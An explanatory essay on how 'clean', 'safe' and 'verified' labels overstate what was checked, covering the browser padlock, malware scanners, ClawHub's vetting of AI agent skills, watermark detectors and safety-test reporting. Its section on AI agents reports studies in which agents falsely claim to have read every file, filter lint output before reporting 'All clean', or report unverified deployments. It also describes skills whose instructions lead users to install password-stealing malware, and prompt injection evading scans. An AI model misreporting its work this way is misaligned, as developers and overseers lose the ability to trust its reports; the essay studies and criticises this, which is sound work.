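One possible remedy is to label human-made images too, much as the "TRUE" stamp labelled headlines. YouTube already displays "Captured with a camera" in a video's description when its metadata confirm this. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) also make a case for labelling both kinds. They recorded the brain activity of 30 people looking at faces and found that it varied with the label, but not clearly with whether the face was real. Labelling human-made images would help only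 if the labels were accurate, because a wrong label will mislead viewers who can't check it against the image. Even an accurate "Captured with a camera" label could mislead someone who takes it to mean that the story is true.

### The browser padlock

For decades, web browsers showed a reassuring padlock beside some web addresses. It meant that the browser's connection to the site was encrypted, using the HTTPS protocol, so nobody in between could read or alter the data. It did not mean that the site's owner was honest. A criminal who sets up a fake bank site can encrypt the connection too, and will still receive any password a victim enters.

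Three Google employees surveyed 1,880 American Chrome users for *It builds trust with the customers* (von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, 2022) and found that 89 percent had misconceptions about the padlock. The test was strict, because participants could tick several meanings and only the 11 percent who ticked nothing beyond the security of the connection counted as correct. Another 59 percent ticked the right meaning along with others, and 30 percent missed it. So most people knew roughly what the padlock was for but expected too much of it. About half thought it meant that the site was a safe place to enter data.

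The participants also looked at a mock-up of an unfamiliar online shop. Everyone saw the same shop, but the browser showed either the padlock, a neutral "tune" icon that looks like a pair of sliders, or no icon.

| Icon beside the address | Would probably continue with the order |
|---|---|
| Padlock | 74% |
| Tune icon | 53% |
| No icon | 50% |

When the padlock was missing, about a quarter of participants mentioned its absence when explaining their judgement. Few of these participants would have gone ahead with the order (21 percent with the tune icon and 17 percent with no icon). They had learned to expect the padlock and read its absence as a warning, even though nothing about the shop had changed. A panel that described the connection in words reassured them, and 78 percent of them then said they would continue, with either design.

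Von Zezschwitz and colleagues acknowledge that the survey probably exaggerates how much people rely on the padlock, because it asked them to think about whether they trusted the shop. Shoppers in a hurry may not look at the address bar at all. But the researchers also cite an experiment by Ma et al. in which more people clicked on links in fraudulent emails, or entered passwords on fake sites, when the browser showed signs of HTTPS.

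In 2023 Google replaced the padlock in Chrome with the tune icon. By then most websites used HTTPS, including many fraudulent ones, so seeing a padlock barely changed the odds that a site was honest. Chrome continued to mark unencrypted pages "Not secure". Relying on a warning alone makes sense for encryption because the browser checks every connection automatically and rarely gets it wrong. Both c and s in the formula for missing flags are therefore close to 1, and a missing warning is very strong evidence that the connection is encrypted. Fact-checkers cannot come close to that coverage, so readers of headlines need to be able to tell "unchecked" from "checked and true", a distinction browser users can mostly ignore.

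### Negative screening tests

Doctors have long worried that a clean screening test might leave patients too confident. Suppose that 8 in 1,000 people have a certain cancer and a screening test finds six of the eight. A negative result lowers a person's probability of having the cancer from 0.8 to about 0.2 percent, so relief is justified. But if that person later develops a symptom 50 times as common in people with the cancer as in people without it, the probability rises to about 9 percent. A patient who ignores the symptom because the test was clear is giving an old result too much weight.

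Reviewers have found little sign that negative screening results often cause false reassurance. In *Do negative screening test results cause false reassurance?*, Cooper, Harvie and French (2017) gathered nine studies that compared people with a negative result to a control group. The differences were typically small, and few were statistically significant. But the reviewers thought the studies had a high risk of bias and often measured behaviour poorly, so an effect on a minority of patients could have gone unnoticed.

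Patients who already had symptoms when they got the all-clear are a greater concern. In *Over-reassurance and undersupport after a 'false alarm'*, Renzi, Whitaker and Wardle (2015) reviewed research on people whose doctors had investigated a possible cancer and found none. Some later put off seeking help for new symptoms because the earlier result had reassured them. Others did so because they had felt dismissed the first time and did not want to seem to be making a fuss. More careful wording of the result might help the first group, but the second group also needs to hear that they were right to come and should come back if anything changes.

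## How labels in AI tools overstate what was checked

Engineers who build scanners often take care to distinguish "we found nothing" from "this is harmless". Other people tend to drop that distinction later, when they turn the scanner's output into a badge.

VirusTotal, a Google service, scans files with dozens of antivirus engines and shows each engine's result. Google Threat Intelligence's *File Analyses*, which documents these results, lists eight categories. The result is "harmless" if the engine classifies the file as not malicious, and "undetected" if it has "no opinion". Other categories cover engines that ran out of time, failed, or could not read that type of file.

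On VirusTotal's website, an engine that detected nothing gets a green tick. VirusTotal's help page *What does the green circle with a white tick mark icon mean?* explains that the company avoids the word "clean" because antivirus products "do not tell you whether a file is goodware, they just flag maliciousness". But a green tick means "all good" almost everywhere else. The conference paper *VirusTotal tips, tricks and myths* (2018) listed "Lack of detection on VirusTotal means the file is safe" among the myths it set out to debunk.

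VirusTotal is less careful with web addresses. Its *Reports* defines a "clean site" as one with no malware detected, and the sample data in its *Analyses* puts "clean" sites in the "harmless" category. So VirusTotal itself turns "no malware detected" into "harmless". It puts a site that a reviewer never looked at under "undetected", the same category it uses for a file that an engine scanned without finding anything.

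### What a green badge merges

The security company OPSWAT separates three results that a simpler product might show in green. According to its *Report Verdict*, "benign" means the file matches a list of known software or has a valid certificate from a reputable vendor. "No threat" means OPSWAT could analyse the file and found no sign of abilities typical of malware. "Unknown" covers unsupported files, files with too little data to judge, and analyses that crashed. OPSWAT recommends no action for "benign" and "no threat", but further malware analysis for "unknown".

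Each verdict also has a numerical threat level, which makes the distinction easy to miss. "Benign" is −1, "unknown" is 0, "no threat" runs from 0.1 to 0.25, and "suspicious" is 0.5. A programmer who shows a green badge for everything below 0.5 will give one to files that crashed the analysis, because those are rated "unknown". Sorting by threat level will make the crashed files look safer than the ones OPSWAT analysed without finding a threat.

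Suppose that one file in 100 is malicious, and that a scanner catches 90 percent of the malicious files it can read and never raises a false alarm. A file that it reads and passes has about a 0.1 percent chance of being malicious. If it can't read a fifth of all files, each of those still has a 1 percent chance of being malicious. If both groups get the same green badge, about 0.3 percent of the files with the badge are malicious, nearly three times what users would expect from the scanner's sensitivity. That share would rise once attackers noticed that unreadable files also get the badge.

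### Approved skills on ClawHub

OpenClaw is an AI agent that people run on their own computers, where it can execute commands, edit files and use the internet. Users extend it with "skills", small packages built around a file of instructions, and most users get them from a marketplace called ClawHub. In February 2026, VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* reported that hundreds of the 3,016 skills analysed showed malicious characteristics, and that one user had published 314 malicious skills.

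No antivirus engine flagged "Yahoo Finance", one of that user's skills. The package contained almost no code, but its instructions told people to first download and run a program from somewhere else. On a Mac, the program was a version of Atomic Stealer, which collects passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. When VirusTotal submitted that program to the engines, 16 recognised it. "Undetected" was accurate for the package because the malware was outside it. VirusTotal caught the skill with Code Insight, a tool that uses one of Google's AI models to read the whole package, including the instructions.

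The same month, OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal would scan every skill on ClawHub, using Code Insight as well as the antivirus engines. ClawHub would automatically approve skills with a "benign" verdict from Code Insight, put a warning on suspicious ones and block malicious ones. Further down in the announcement, OpenClaw reminds users that "a clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe".

Automatic approval is a reasonable way to run a busy marketplace. But a user who sees that ClawHub approved a skill will probably assume that somebody decided it was safe, when in fact an AI model read it and found nothing wrong. The antivirus engines detect known malware. Code Insight can also spot new suspicious instructions, such as an order to download a program from an untrusted source. Neither shows everything an agent will do when it follows the skill's instructions, and OpenClaw warned that the scan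 could miss a carefully written prompt injection, which is text that tricks an AI model into obeying an attacker.

A verdict can also leave out doubts that the reviewer wrote down. In February 2026, ClawHub's own AI reviewer rated a skill called Moltcops "benign" with medium confidence, but its summary on ClawHub's *Moltcops Skill* (2026) added that it could not fully verify what the skill's script would do when it ran.

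OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, the guide to ClawHub's current labels, gives "62/62 vendors flagged this skill as clean" as an example of how ClawHub reports VirusTotal's results. In another example, two of 64 vendors flag a skill as malicious, one flags it as suspicious, and the other 61 "flagged it as clean". VirusTotal's *Reports* does not list "clean" as a possible finding for files, so these vendors presumably returned "undetected". ClawHub uses a word that VirusTotal deliberately left out, and "flagged" makes it sound as if each vendor had vouched for the skill.

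The table follows one such result from the antivirus engine to the user.

| Where the result appears | What it looks like | What has been lost |
|---|---|---|
| Antivirus engine | No match with known malware | Nothing yet |
| VirusTotal's data | "undetected" | Which kinds of harm the engine could have recognised |
| VirusTotal's website | Green tick | The explanation that the engine has "no opinion" |
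| ClawHub's audit page | "62/62 vendors flagged this skill as clean" | The difference between not flagging a skill and clearing it |
| ClawHub's overall status | "Pass" | Which scanners ran, and any findings that ClawHub rated low risk |

The ClawHub page for one skill shows the label "65/65 vendors flagged this skill as clean" alongside six findings from another scanner, NVIDIA's SkillSpector. According to ClawHub's *Skill Review*, the skill does not adequately disclose that it can alter security findings and read a stored VirusTotal password. This doesn't make it malware, since it needs the password to look up scan results. In March, ClawHub had rated version 0.2.4 "benign" with high confidence, and its *Skill Review* (2026) described the skill's behaviour as "proportionate and expected". The skill may have changed since then, or the reviewers may have become stricter. A user who sees only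 "benign", without a version or date, would not know to check for either change.

ClawHub handles some gaps better. It has separate statuses for unfinished audits ("Pending") and failed audits ("Error"). When one of its newer scanners could not read compiled Python files, OpenClaw made ClawHub reject skills that contained them. But when ClawHub has no vendor counts from VirusTotal, it prints "No VirusTotal findings", which most people would take to mean that VirusTotal had scanned the skill and found nothing.

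### How often the scanners disagree

A clean result from one scanner is weak evidence about harms that only another scanner looks for. *ClawHub Security Signals*, by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, compared three scanners on 67,453 skills: VirusTotal; SkillSpector, which looks for risky instructions and excessive permissions; and a program that searches for dangerous patterns in code and text. Of the skills that at least one scanner flagged, 81.9 percent were flagged by only one, and just 468 skills were flagged by all three.

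ClawHub's automated review rated 206 of the skills malicious. VirusTotal had flagged 150 of them (73 percent), and no scanner had flagged 50 of them. The 73 percent doesn't measure VirusTotal's sensitivity, because the review weighs the scanners' results, including VirusTotal's, together with other evidence. The published verdicts also come from an AI model, and Koc and colleagues warn against treating them as established fact.

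Even this study combines results that should be kept separate. Koc and colleagues count a skill as "non-positive" for a scanner if the scan was clean, out of date, failed or missing. On that basis, SkillSpector flagged only 14 of the 206 malicious skills, or 6.8 percent. But the other 192 had no SkillSpector result, so SkillSpector flagged every malicious skill for which it had one. Koc and colleagues mention the missing results, but OpenClaw's blog post announcing the findings gave the 6.8 percent without them and attributed the difference between the scanners to the kinds of risk each one detects. The 6.8 percent mostly reflects missing results, though OpenClaw's explanation may be partly right.

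### Watermarks that a detector cannot find

Google adds an invisible watermark called SynthID to images, video and audio that its AI models generate. Since November 2025, people have been able to upload an image to Gemini, Google's chatbot, and ask whether Google's AI made it. If Gemini finds the watermark, that is strong evidence that Google's AI made the image. It is harder to decide what to tell people when Gemini doesn't find one.

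Google's current help page, *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, tells users that if Gemini detects no watermark, "it means the image or video wasn't created or edited by Google AI", though another company's AI could have made it. But the same page says that the watermark may become undetectable after many alterations, and that very simple images or small edits may not carry a detectable one. Gemini could therefore find no watermark in an image that Google's AI made.

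How much this matters depends on how often watermarks survive. Suppose Google's AI made one in ten of the images people check. If the detector finds 90 percent of the watermarks and has no false positives, an image without a detected watermark has about a 1 percent chance of being Google's. If cropping, compression and reposting reduce the detection rate to 50 percent, the chance is about 5 percent. "Probably not made by Google AI" would be fair in both cases, but the help page leaves out "probably" and gives no detection rate.

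Gemini has repeated the overclaim to users. TechRadar's *You can now ask the Gemini app if an image was made* tested the feature at launch with a random image from the internet. Gemini answered that the image was "not made with Google AI" and that it could not determine whether another AI tool had made it. The article also tested an image from ChatGPT, which had no SynthID watermark at the time. Gemini used visual clues to classify it as AI-generated, but its answer seemed tentative.

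According to *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* (Kohli and Richardson, 2025), Gemini was designed to check an image for a watermark and then use "its own reasoning" to answer. A user can therefore get a detector's result and a chatbot's opinion in the same paragraph, with no easy way to tell how much of the answer rests on each.

The chatbot can also misreport the detector's result. Schenk reported in *Warning*, a July 2026 article for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, that Gemini kept repeating its answer about the first file in a chat when users uploaded another. After checking a real photograph, it reported no watermark in an image that Gemini had generated. When the generated image came first, it reported a watermark in the real photograph. Schenk suspected that the mix-up happened between the detector and the chatbot's answer. Google fixed the fault that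 month, but until then a fact-checker could have cleared a fake or discredited a real photograph even if the detector was working properly.

OpenAI words its own results more cautiously. It launched a public tool for checking images in May 2026, and *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) promised that the tool would not draw a definitive conclusion if it found no signal. OpenAI now tells users that its tools could still have processed a file in which no signal is found. The watermark might have degraded, for instance, or the file might predate the watermarking system.

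According to OpenAI's *Content provenance*, the data OpenAI sends to other companies' software also reports each check separately and gives no overall verdict. For images, the checks cover Content Credentials, a signed record of a file's origin, and SynthID watermarks. If a check does not apply to a type of file, it is left out instead of returning "not_detected". However, an image with no credentials and an image with invalid ones both get "not_detected". Only a second field shows the difference, and developers might not display it on their websites.

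For text, OpenAI's published detection rates show that the absence of a detected watermark can be weak evidence that ChatGPT was not used. In tests with a 1 percent false alarm rate, its detector caught 69.0 percent of watermarked Spanish texts but only 42.2 percent of Romanian ones. If half of a collection of Romanian texts came from ChatGPT with the watermark on, a text the detector did not flag would still have about a 37 percent chance of being one of them. For a Spanish collection with the same mix, the chance would be about 24 percent. OpenAI has since found that it can raise the lower detection rates by strengthening the watermark.

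Google's wording has the advantage of giving people an answer, which will usually be correct for an unaltered file. But many people check an image because they suspect someone is trying to deceive them, and a deceiver has good reason to alter the file first.

### Two answers for every question

Some AI tools can only answer "safe" or "unsafe". Meta's Llama Guard, an AI model that developers use to screen messages to and from chatbots, compares each message with a list of hazard categories. If the message matches one, Llama Guard prints "unsafe" and the category's code. Otherwise it prints "safe", which means only that it found no violation of the categories on its list.

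A "safe" label depends on the list of categories being checked, just as the result for the company's 520 requests depended on the scoring rule. Developers can change the categories, so the same message might be "unsafe" in one product and "safe" in another. Suppose that 1 percent of messages are harmful, the list covers 70 percent of the harmful ones, and the classifier catches 90 percent of those covered, with no false alarms. It then catches 63 percent of all harmful messages, and a message labeled "safe" still has a 0.37 percent chance of being harmful. A developer who knew only the 90 percent figure would expect a 0.1 percent chance.

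A classifier with only two labels has no output for messages it can't classify reliably. If a message is in a language the classifier handles poorly, it still outputs one of the two labels. Developers who want a third option have to build it around the classifier, for example by sending messages in unsupported languages to a person.

The same problem affects tools that explain their verdicts. A scanner called ScanMalware labelled VirusTotal's home page "Safe Website" with 85 percent confidence. The verdict was presumably right, but ScanMalware's *Security Scan Report* lists "Domain age information unavailable" among the "safety factors", which treats missing information as a reason for confidence. The report also lists the site's long registration history, which is hard to reconcile with not knowing the site's age.

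A developer could easily replace "safe" with "no listed violation found." The longer phrase still doesn't show how good the classifier is, but it prompts the reader to ask what was on the list.

### AI agents that vouch for their own work

AI agents now write many such labels about their own work. A programmer asks an agent to fix a bug and later gets a message that the work is done and all tests pass. The agent did the work, chose the checks and wrote the report, so the programmer has no independent account unless they read the record of what the agent did.

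*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurate these reports are by asking agents running on 12 AI models to review collections of files. The tasks included checking a billing service for security problems and vetting mathematical proofs. All the files would have fitted into the models' working memory. The researchers recorded every file the agents opened and counted a file as covered if the agent saw even one line that appeared nowhere else.

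Even by this lenient standard, the agents left at least one file unread in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs. In 52.8 percent of these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed to have read everything, and in another 27.5 percent it didn't mention the unread files. The agent admitted that its review was incomplete in only about one in five of these cases.

| Model | Reviews that covered every file | Incomplete reviews with a false claim of completeness | Incomplete reviews that left the gap unmentioned |
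|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 74% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 58% | 37% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 56% | 40% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 10% | 66% |

Agents covered every file in 366 runs and falsely claimed to have done so in 409. Even if they reported full coverage in all 366, only 47 percent of their claims to have covered every file would be true.

The unread files mattered because Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in them. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 percent of the defects, compared with 32 percent for agents that covered every file. Some of this difference could come from the tasks, since the defects may have been harder to find in the tasks where agents skipped more files. But reading clearly mattered, because agents reported 83 percent of the defects when they had seen all the relevant lines and only 2 percent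 when they had not.

Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more than those that overclaimed, 77 percent. But their reports were more useful in one respect, because readers knew that someone still had to check the rest.

The rates would probably be lower in ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues used only five tasks, which they made demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce overclaims. Another AI model judged what the agents had claimed, although the count of unread files came directly from the record. Making agents delegate work to other agents increased the number of files covered, but most of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading.

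Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports that agents had written for real developers during everyday programming against the records of the agents' work. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 percent of the reports. That figure includes otherwise accurate reports with a wrong number and reports that incorrectly explained a fault the agent had fixed, so it is not the share of tasks that failed.

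Earlier models also made false reports of this kind. Smyth and colleagues cite a 2025 investigation of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 as evidence that agents claim actions they never took. OpenAI attributed the problem to training that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and later trained models to admit failure on impossible tasks. The newer GPT-5.6 models still falsely claimed a complete review in 48 percent of the runs where their review was incomplete.

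In one case that Yang and colleagues describe, an agent ran Biome, a program that checks code for errors, but kept only the lines of output containing the word "Checked". That left "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." and the agent reported "All clean". Biome prints that line even when it has found errors, and the agent had filtered out the lines that could have reported them. A later check found an error.

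An agent can also report its tests accurately and still be wrong about the software. One agent was asked to repair a plug-in that froze when it started. The new version passed a test in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that it would start without hanging. But the test had used a stand-in for the real program, and the plug-in froze again when the user tried it. Another agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent the finished code to the wrong place. A third reported that a service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had examined the previous version.

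Yang and colleagues describe cases that show why "all tests pass" supports less than people tend to assume, though they don't measure how often passing tests hide a failure. The tests cover only what somebody thought to test, in the version of the code the agent ran them on. When the agent writes both the code and the tests, it can make the same mistake in both.

One remedy is to have a second AI model check the report. When Yang and colleagues gave a strong model the report and the record and only asked it to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60 percent of them. A version with detailed instructions about common kinds of false claim caught 87 percent. Because even that version missed 13 percent, a product that labelled every report without a flagged claim "verified" would still overstate what was checked.

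Software can report simple facts without relying on the agent's account. The program that runs an agent already records which files the agent opened and which tests it ran. It could print "opened 31 of 40 files" or "225 tests passed on the version saved at 14:02" from that record, much as Smyth and colleagues counted unread files. The agent then couldn't overstate how much work it did, though the label wouldn't show whether the work was good.

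### Redesigning one badge

ClawHub's label "62/62 vendors flagged this skill as clean" would be a good one to fix first, because most of the information it leaves out already exists. The table shows a possible replacement label, written for a made-up skill.

| Part of the badge | Wording |
|---|---|
| State | No known malware found |
| Scope | 62 of 65 antivirus engines scanned the files in version 1.4 |
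| Date | 3 December 2026 |
| Not checked | Programs it downloads, and what it does when it runs |

The first line states the harm the engines looked for, so readers know what "clean" covers. The second line gives the version and shows that three engines did not finish. The last line would have warned people about the "Yahoo Finance" skill, whose package contained no malware until someone followed its instructions.

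The badge also needs other states. "Not scanned" should replace "No VirusTotal findings" when there are no results, and "scan failed" and "file type not supported" should stay separate from "no known malware found". When the author changes the skill, the badge should switch to "out of date" until the next scan. Files that match a list of known software, such as those OPSWAT calls "benign", could be labelled "recognised file". Showing all of these in green would be misleading, so the badge for "no known malware found" should be grey.

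ClawHub already provides most of this information, but on different pages, so what users learn depends on which page they open. One plug-in's page describes VirusTotal's data as "currently stale", though OpenClaw could have shown an old clean result instead. On another page, ClawHub (2026) gives the date of the audit and notes that its reviewer does not run the skill.

Most users won't read four lines. People misread even the browser padlock after years of seeing it, and the MBA students who read a limited assurance report still trusted it too much after being quizzed on it. OpenClaw tries to avoid clutter by hiding low-confidence findings from its public summary so that the page "stays focused on useful evidence". If every skill carries the same warning that nobody checked what it does when it runs, people will soon stop noticing the warning.

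This is a good reason to put the most important words first and keep them short. Someone who reads only "No known malware found" learns something true, unlike someone who reads only "clean". The label can give the scope and date in smaller type and mention only the unchecked item most likely to matter for that skill. For "Yahoo Finance", that would be the program people are told to download.

The details are also useful to security teams and software. A company's security team might read them closely before deciding once for thousands of employees, and software can use them to enforce a rule such as "install only skills scanned in the past week". Neither is possible if the label contains only "clean" or "Pass".

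A more cautious badge could still do harm. Some people would avoid useful skills because a grey label looked like a warning, and others might install skills from places that don't scan them and so have no grey labels. ClawHub could find out by showing each version of the badge to a few hundred users and asking whether a skill with that badge could still steal their passwords.

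## What an honest report of a clean result contains

A badge has room for only a few words, so it should link to a report with the details. The table lists what a reader needs from that report and the mistake each item prevents.

| Field | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Harm looked for | Taking a test for help with crimes as a test for leaks of private data |
| Items and conditions covered | Applying a result for typed English to Spanish or to photographs |
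| Procedure, including earlier runs | Mistaking a lenient grader for a safe assistant, or a twentieth attempt for a first |
| Trial unit and count | Counting 500 messages from five attackers as 500 trials |
| Measured sensitivity, with the positive control | Trusting a check that could not have found the harm |
| Upper bound | Reading zero failures as a harm rate of zero |
| What nobody tested | Assuming that anything the report leaves out has passed |
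| Who tested, with what access | Mistaking a company's own check for an outside one, or three days' work for three months' |
| Date, version and expiry | Relying on a result for a model that the company has since replaced |

The company with the 520 requests could fill in most of this from its own records, but measuring sensitivity would require new tests on known cases.

An honest report states what counts as one trial, because leaving this vague can make a good test impossible to interpret. In Anthropic's Claude 2 report, four of 328 prompts were flagged. From this, Kaur calculates with 95 percent confidence that between 0.33 and 3.09 percent of such prompts would be flagged. But users receive answers, and outsiders can't work out the rate per answer because Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 answers it sampled were harmful.

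The expiry field needs to list both a date and the events that would invalidate the result sooner. The company can change the model at any time, and attackers learn new methods even if the model stays the same.

### Two templates

Kaur proposes a 22-row reporting template that developers would fill in once for each kind of harm. Most rows contain numbers, such as the count of independent trials, the upper bound and the test's success rate against a model known to be dangerous. One row is for the strongest claim the result supports, chosen from a "ladder" of five claims.

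A developer can make five claims about a clean run, each stronger than the last. The first states only the upper bound on the harm rate, which any number of clean requests can support. The second is that the run halves the odds that the model has a given harm rate rather than half that rate. The third is that a model with the given rate would have had less than a 5 percent chance of passing. The fourth and fifth are that the run cuts the odds in the second claim tenfold and a hundredfold. The table shows the strongest claim a clean run can support.

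| Harm rate of concern | 520 clean requests | 2,100 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Tenfold cut | Hundredfold cut | Hundredfold cut |
| 1 in 1,000 | Upper bound only | Odds halved | Hundredfold cut |
| 1 in 10,000 | Upper bound only | Upper bound only | Hundredfold cut |
| 1 in 100,000 | Upper bound only | Upper bound only | Upper bound only |

The company could therefore claim a tenfold cut in the odds of a 1 in 100 harm rate, which Kaur considers stronger than any claim in current system cards. If the worry is a rate of 1 in 10,000, the company should report only that the true rate is probably below 1 in 174.

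The ladder's main weakness is that the developer can pick the harm rate. A company that picks 1 in 100 can make an impressive claim from a test run that would support almost no claim at 1 in 1,000. The template requires developers to set the smallest difference they want to detect before testing, so they can't choose it after seeing the results, but they can still choose an easy target. For serious harms, it would be better if a regulator chose the target.

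Kaur also writes that the template requires no data that laboratories don't already have, which seems too optimistic. One row is for how often the test wrongly succeeds against an acceptable model, which Kaur admits is hard to estimate. Another is for the correlation between similar requests, which nobody can estimate from a clean run. Developers would have to use a cautious upper limit instead, which the template permits.

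In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm measurement reported with exact counts of both failures and trials.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist that focuses on the circumstances of a test. It covers who the auditors were, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed their work. Throughout, auditors should justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit the limits of their findings.

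Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems, published between 2023 and 2025, against this checklist. Eighteen acknowledged limitations, usually in general terms. Only seven specified the auditors' access or resources. Three covered how the auditors were selected, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and even these mostly described people hired to provide human comparison scores. None listed changes that would make the results obsolete, such as further training or a new use for the model.

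The scores measure disclosure rather than the quality of the testing. A developer that couldn't afford an outside review could have earned full marks for that item by saying so and explaining why. But of 21 laws, standards and company policies that the researchers examined, only eight called for disclosures about the integrity of the process, and only two for disclosures about access and resources.

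Both templates cover the harm, the threat and the procedure. *Audit Cards* leaves the statistics to other guides, so an auditor could complete the checklist without giving a sensitivity figure or an upper bound. Kaur's template has no row for who did the testing, who paid them or when the result expires. A developer would need both templates to report all of this.

Neither template requires a team to report earlier runs. A team that kept changing its requests until a run was clean could fill in both truthfully without mentioning the failures. Kaur separately recommends that developers publish their test plans in advance, which would make failed runs harder to hide. A simpler fix would be to add a line such as "this was our third run, and the first two found harmful answers."

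### Rewriting "520 harmful requests, verified safe"

To fill in the missing sensitivity figure, suppose the company seeds its grader's workload with 200 harmful answers, and the grader flags 180 of them, or 90 percent. The upper bound is then 0.64 percent instead of 0.57. Rounding up to 0.7 percent leaves a little room for error in the sensitivity figure. The technical statement could then read:

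> On 1 December 2026, our own staff sent the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench to version 4.2 of the assistant, once each and in English, with its normal safeguards on. Our grading program flagged none of the answers. In a separate check, the program flagged 180 of 200 answers known to be harmful. Assuming the requests are independent, we are 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.7 percent of requests like these would get a harmful answer. This was our only run. We did not test other languages, images, long conversations or attackers who adapt to the assistant's replies. We also have not tried these requests on an assistant known to be dangerous. This result expires on 1 March 2027, or earlier if we change the model, its instructions or its safeguards.

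The public could get this in one sentence:

> In December 2026, we sent version 4.2 of our assistant 520 harmful requests in English and found no harmful answers, so we are 95 percent confident that fewer than 7 in 1,000 requests like these would get one.

A screen has less room:

> No harmful answers found in 520 English requests
> Version 4.2, December 2026
> Rate for such requests: under 7 in 1,000 (95% confidence)

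To check that the three new versions are equally strong, the company can ask what would prove each one wrong. If the assistant gave a harmful answer in Spanish, "verified safe" would be false, but all three could still be true. If an outside laboratory sent version 4.2 thousands of similar English requests and 2 percent got harmful answers, all three would be wrong.

The short versions omit the grader's 90 percent because the company has already built it into the figure of 7 in 1,000. The figure should also account for any failure of the independence assumption. If many of the 520 requests are near copies of each other, the company has to raise the figure in every version, since most readers will never see the caveat in the technical statement. If the screen has room for only one line, the company should use the first, which claims less than the full statement but is still true.

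### Does careful wording help?

Careful wording could frighten people for no good reason. Someone who reads "under 7 in 1,000" might think the company found several harmful answers, when it found none. If a competitor's website says "verified safe", the more honest company could lose customers even though its assistant is no worse. The browser padlock survey gives some reason for hope, since a plain description of the connection reassured shoppers. The company can also lower the number by testing more. With 5,200 independent clean answers, it could write "under 7 in 10,000". The competitor is a harder problem, because the company's better wording doesn't stop the competitor from overclaiming.

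The summary is a good place to state the limits of a test, because policymakers will see them there. Experts interviewed by Staufer and colleagues said that policymakers have limited time and technical knowledge and often read evaluation reports only at a high level. The reports mostly help other evaluators. Even if few people read the details, they are worth publishing, because a few expert readers can find a mistake that affects everyone else.

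But writing takes time that auditors could spend testing, and Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that this is hardest on small organisations. A small team with one day left should probably spend it measuring its grader's sensitivity and describe its own background in one line.

Careful wording can also turn into a disclaimer that mainly protects the writer. "No test is perfect" is true however good or bad the test was, so readers learn nothing from it. "We did not test Spanish" is more useful because a school with Spanish-speaking pupils can act on it. A useful limitation is specific enough that the company would have to rewrite it if it improved the test.

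### Who has to prove what

A company could describe a weak test accurately and still release a dangerous assistant. Whether it should be allowed to release the assistant depends on who has the burden of proof.

*Shifting the burden of proof*, an essay on AI regulation, criticises letting companies release a model as long as outside evaluators find nothing wrong with it. Evaluators usually have less money and access than developers, and may be unable to detect many of the dangers. The essay argues that developers should have to give a government body evidence of safety before release, as drug companies do.

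*Affirmative safety* (2024) turns this into a procedure. A regulator would list the main risks and set a threshold for each, and developers would have to show that their activities keep each risk below its threshold. The paper's illustrative thresholds include 1 in 100,000 for a major global security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. One of its precedents is nuclear regulation, which requires reactor designers to show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years.

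The obvious objection is that no developer could meet such a standard for rare harms. According to Kaur's figures, testers need about 300,000 independent clean requests before a model with a harm rate of 1 in 100,000 has less than a 5 percent chance of passing. That is three times the number Kaur treats as feasible. The thresholds in *Affirmative safety* are even harder to meet, because they limit the chance of a catastrophe rather than the share of harmful answers. A model with a harm rate of 1 in 100,000 would give 10,000 harmful answers in a billion requests, and counting clean answers can't tell the regulator whether any of those could lead to a catastrophe. A strict regulator might have to block every capable model, including many that would do a lot of good.

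Supporters can reply that nobody runs a reactor for 10,000 years before approving its design. Engineers calculate the risk from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, and from how those failures could combine. *Affirmative safety* similarly allows evidence about a model's internal workings, its training, and the company's security and emergency plans. But nobody has failure rates for the parts of a language model, and *Affirmative safety* acknowledged in 2024 that research on model internals had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument. *Shifting the burden of proof* also admits that nobody has concrete answers about what evidence would be enough, and recommends caution until somebody does.

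The comparison with drugs supports a milder rule than its advocates might want. By the rule of three, a trial of 3,000 patients with no cases of liver failure only rules out rates above about 1 in 1,000. Regulators therefore approve drugs knowing that rarer side effects may appear later. They accept this risk because they can withdraw a drug after the first injuries. Withdrawal wouldn't help with a harm that is irreversible the first time it happens.

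It seems reasonable to make the burden of proof depend on the harm. For a harm rate of 1 in 100, 299 clean requests meet the 5 percent standard, so developers can feasibly provide the proof. For rare and catastrophic harms, Kaur suggests that developers state that no feasible number of clean tests can certify the model, and then name the other evidence they rely on. A regulator would still have to decide how much of that evidence is enough, but developers wouldn't be presenting clean tests as a substitute for it.

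### What the US Federal Trade Commission has punished

Companies in the United States must already have evidence for what they advertise. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, took action on this basis in November 2024 against Evolv, which sells AI-powered weapons scanners that more than 800 schools had. The FTC alleged that Evolv advertised the scanners as detecting all weapons, which amounts to claiming 100 percent sensitivity. In October 2022, a school's scanners reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that was then used to stab a student. When officials made the system more sensitive, the false alarm rate reached 50 percent.

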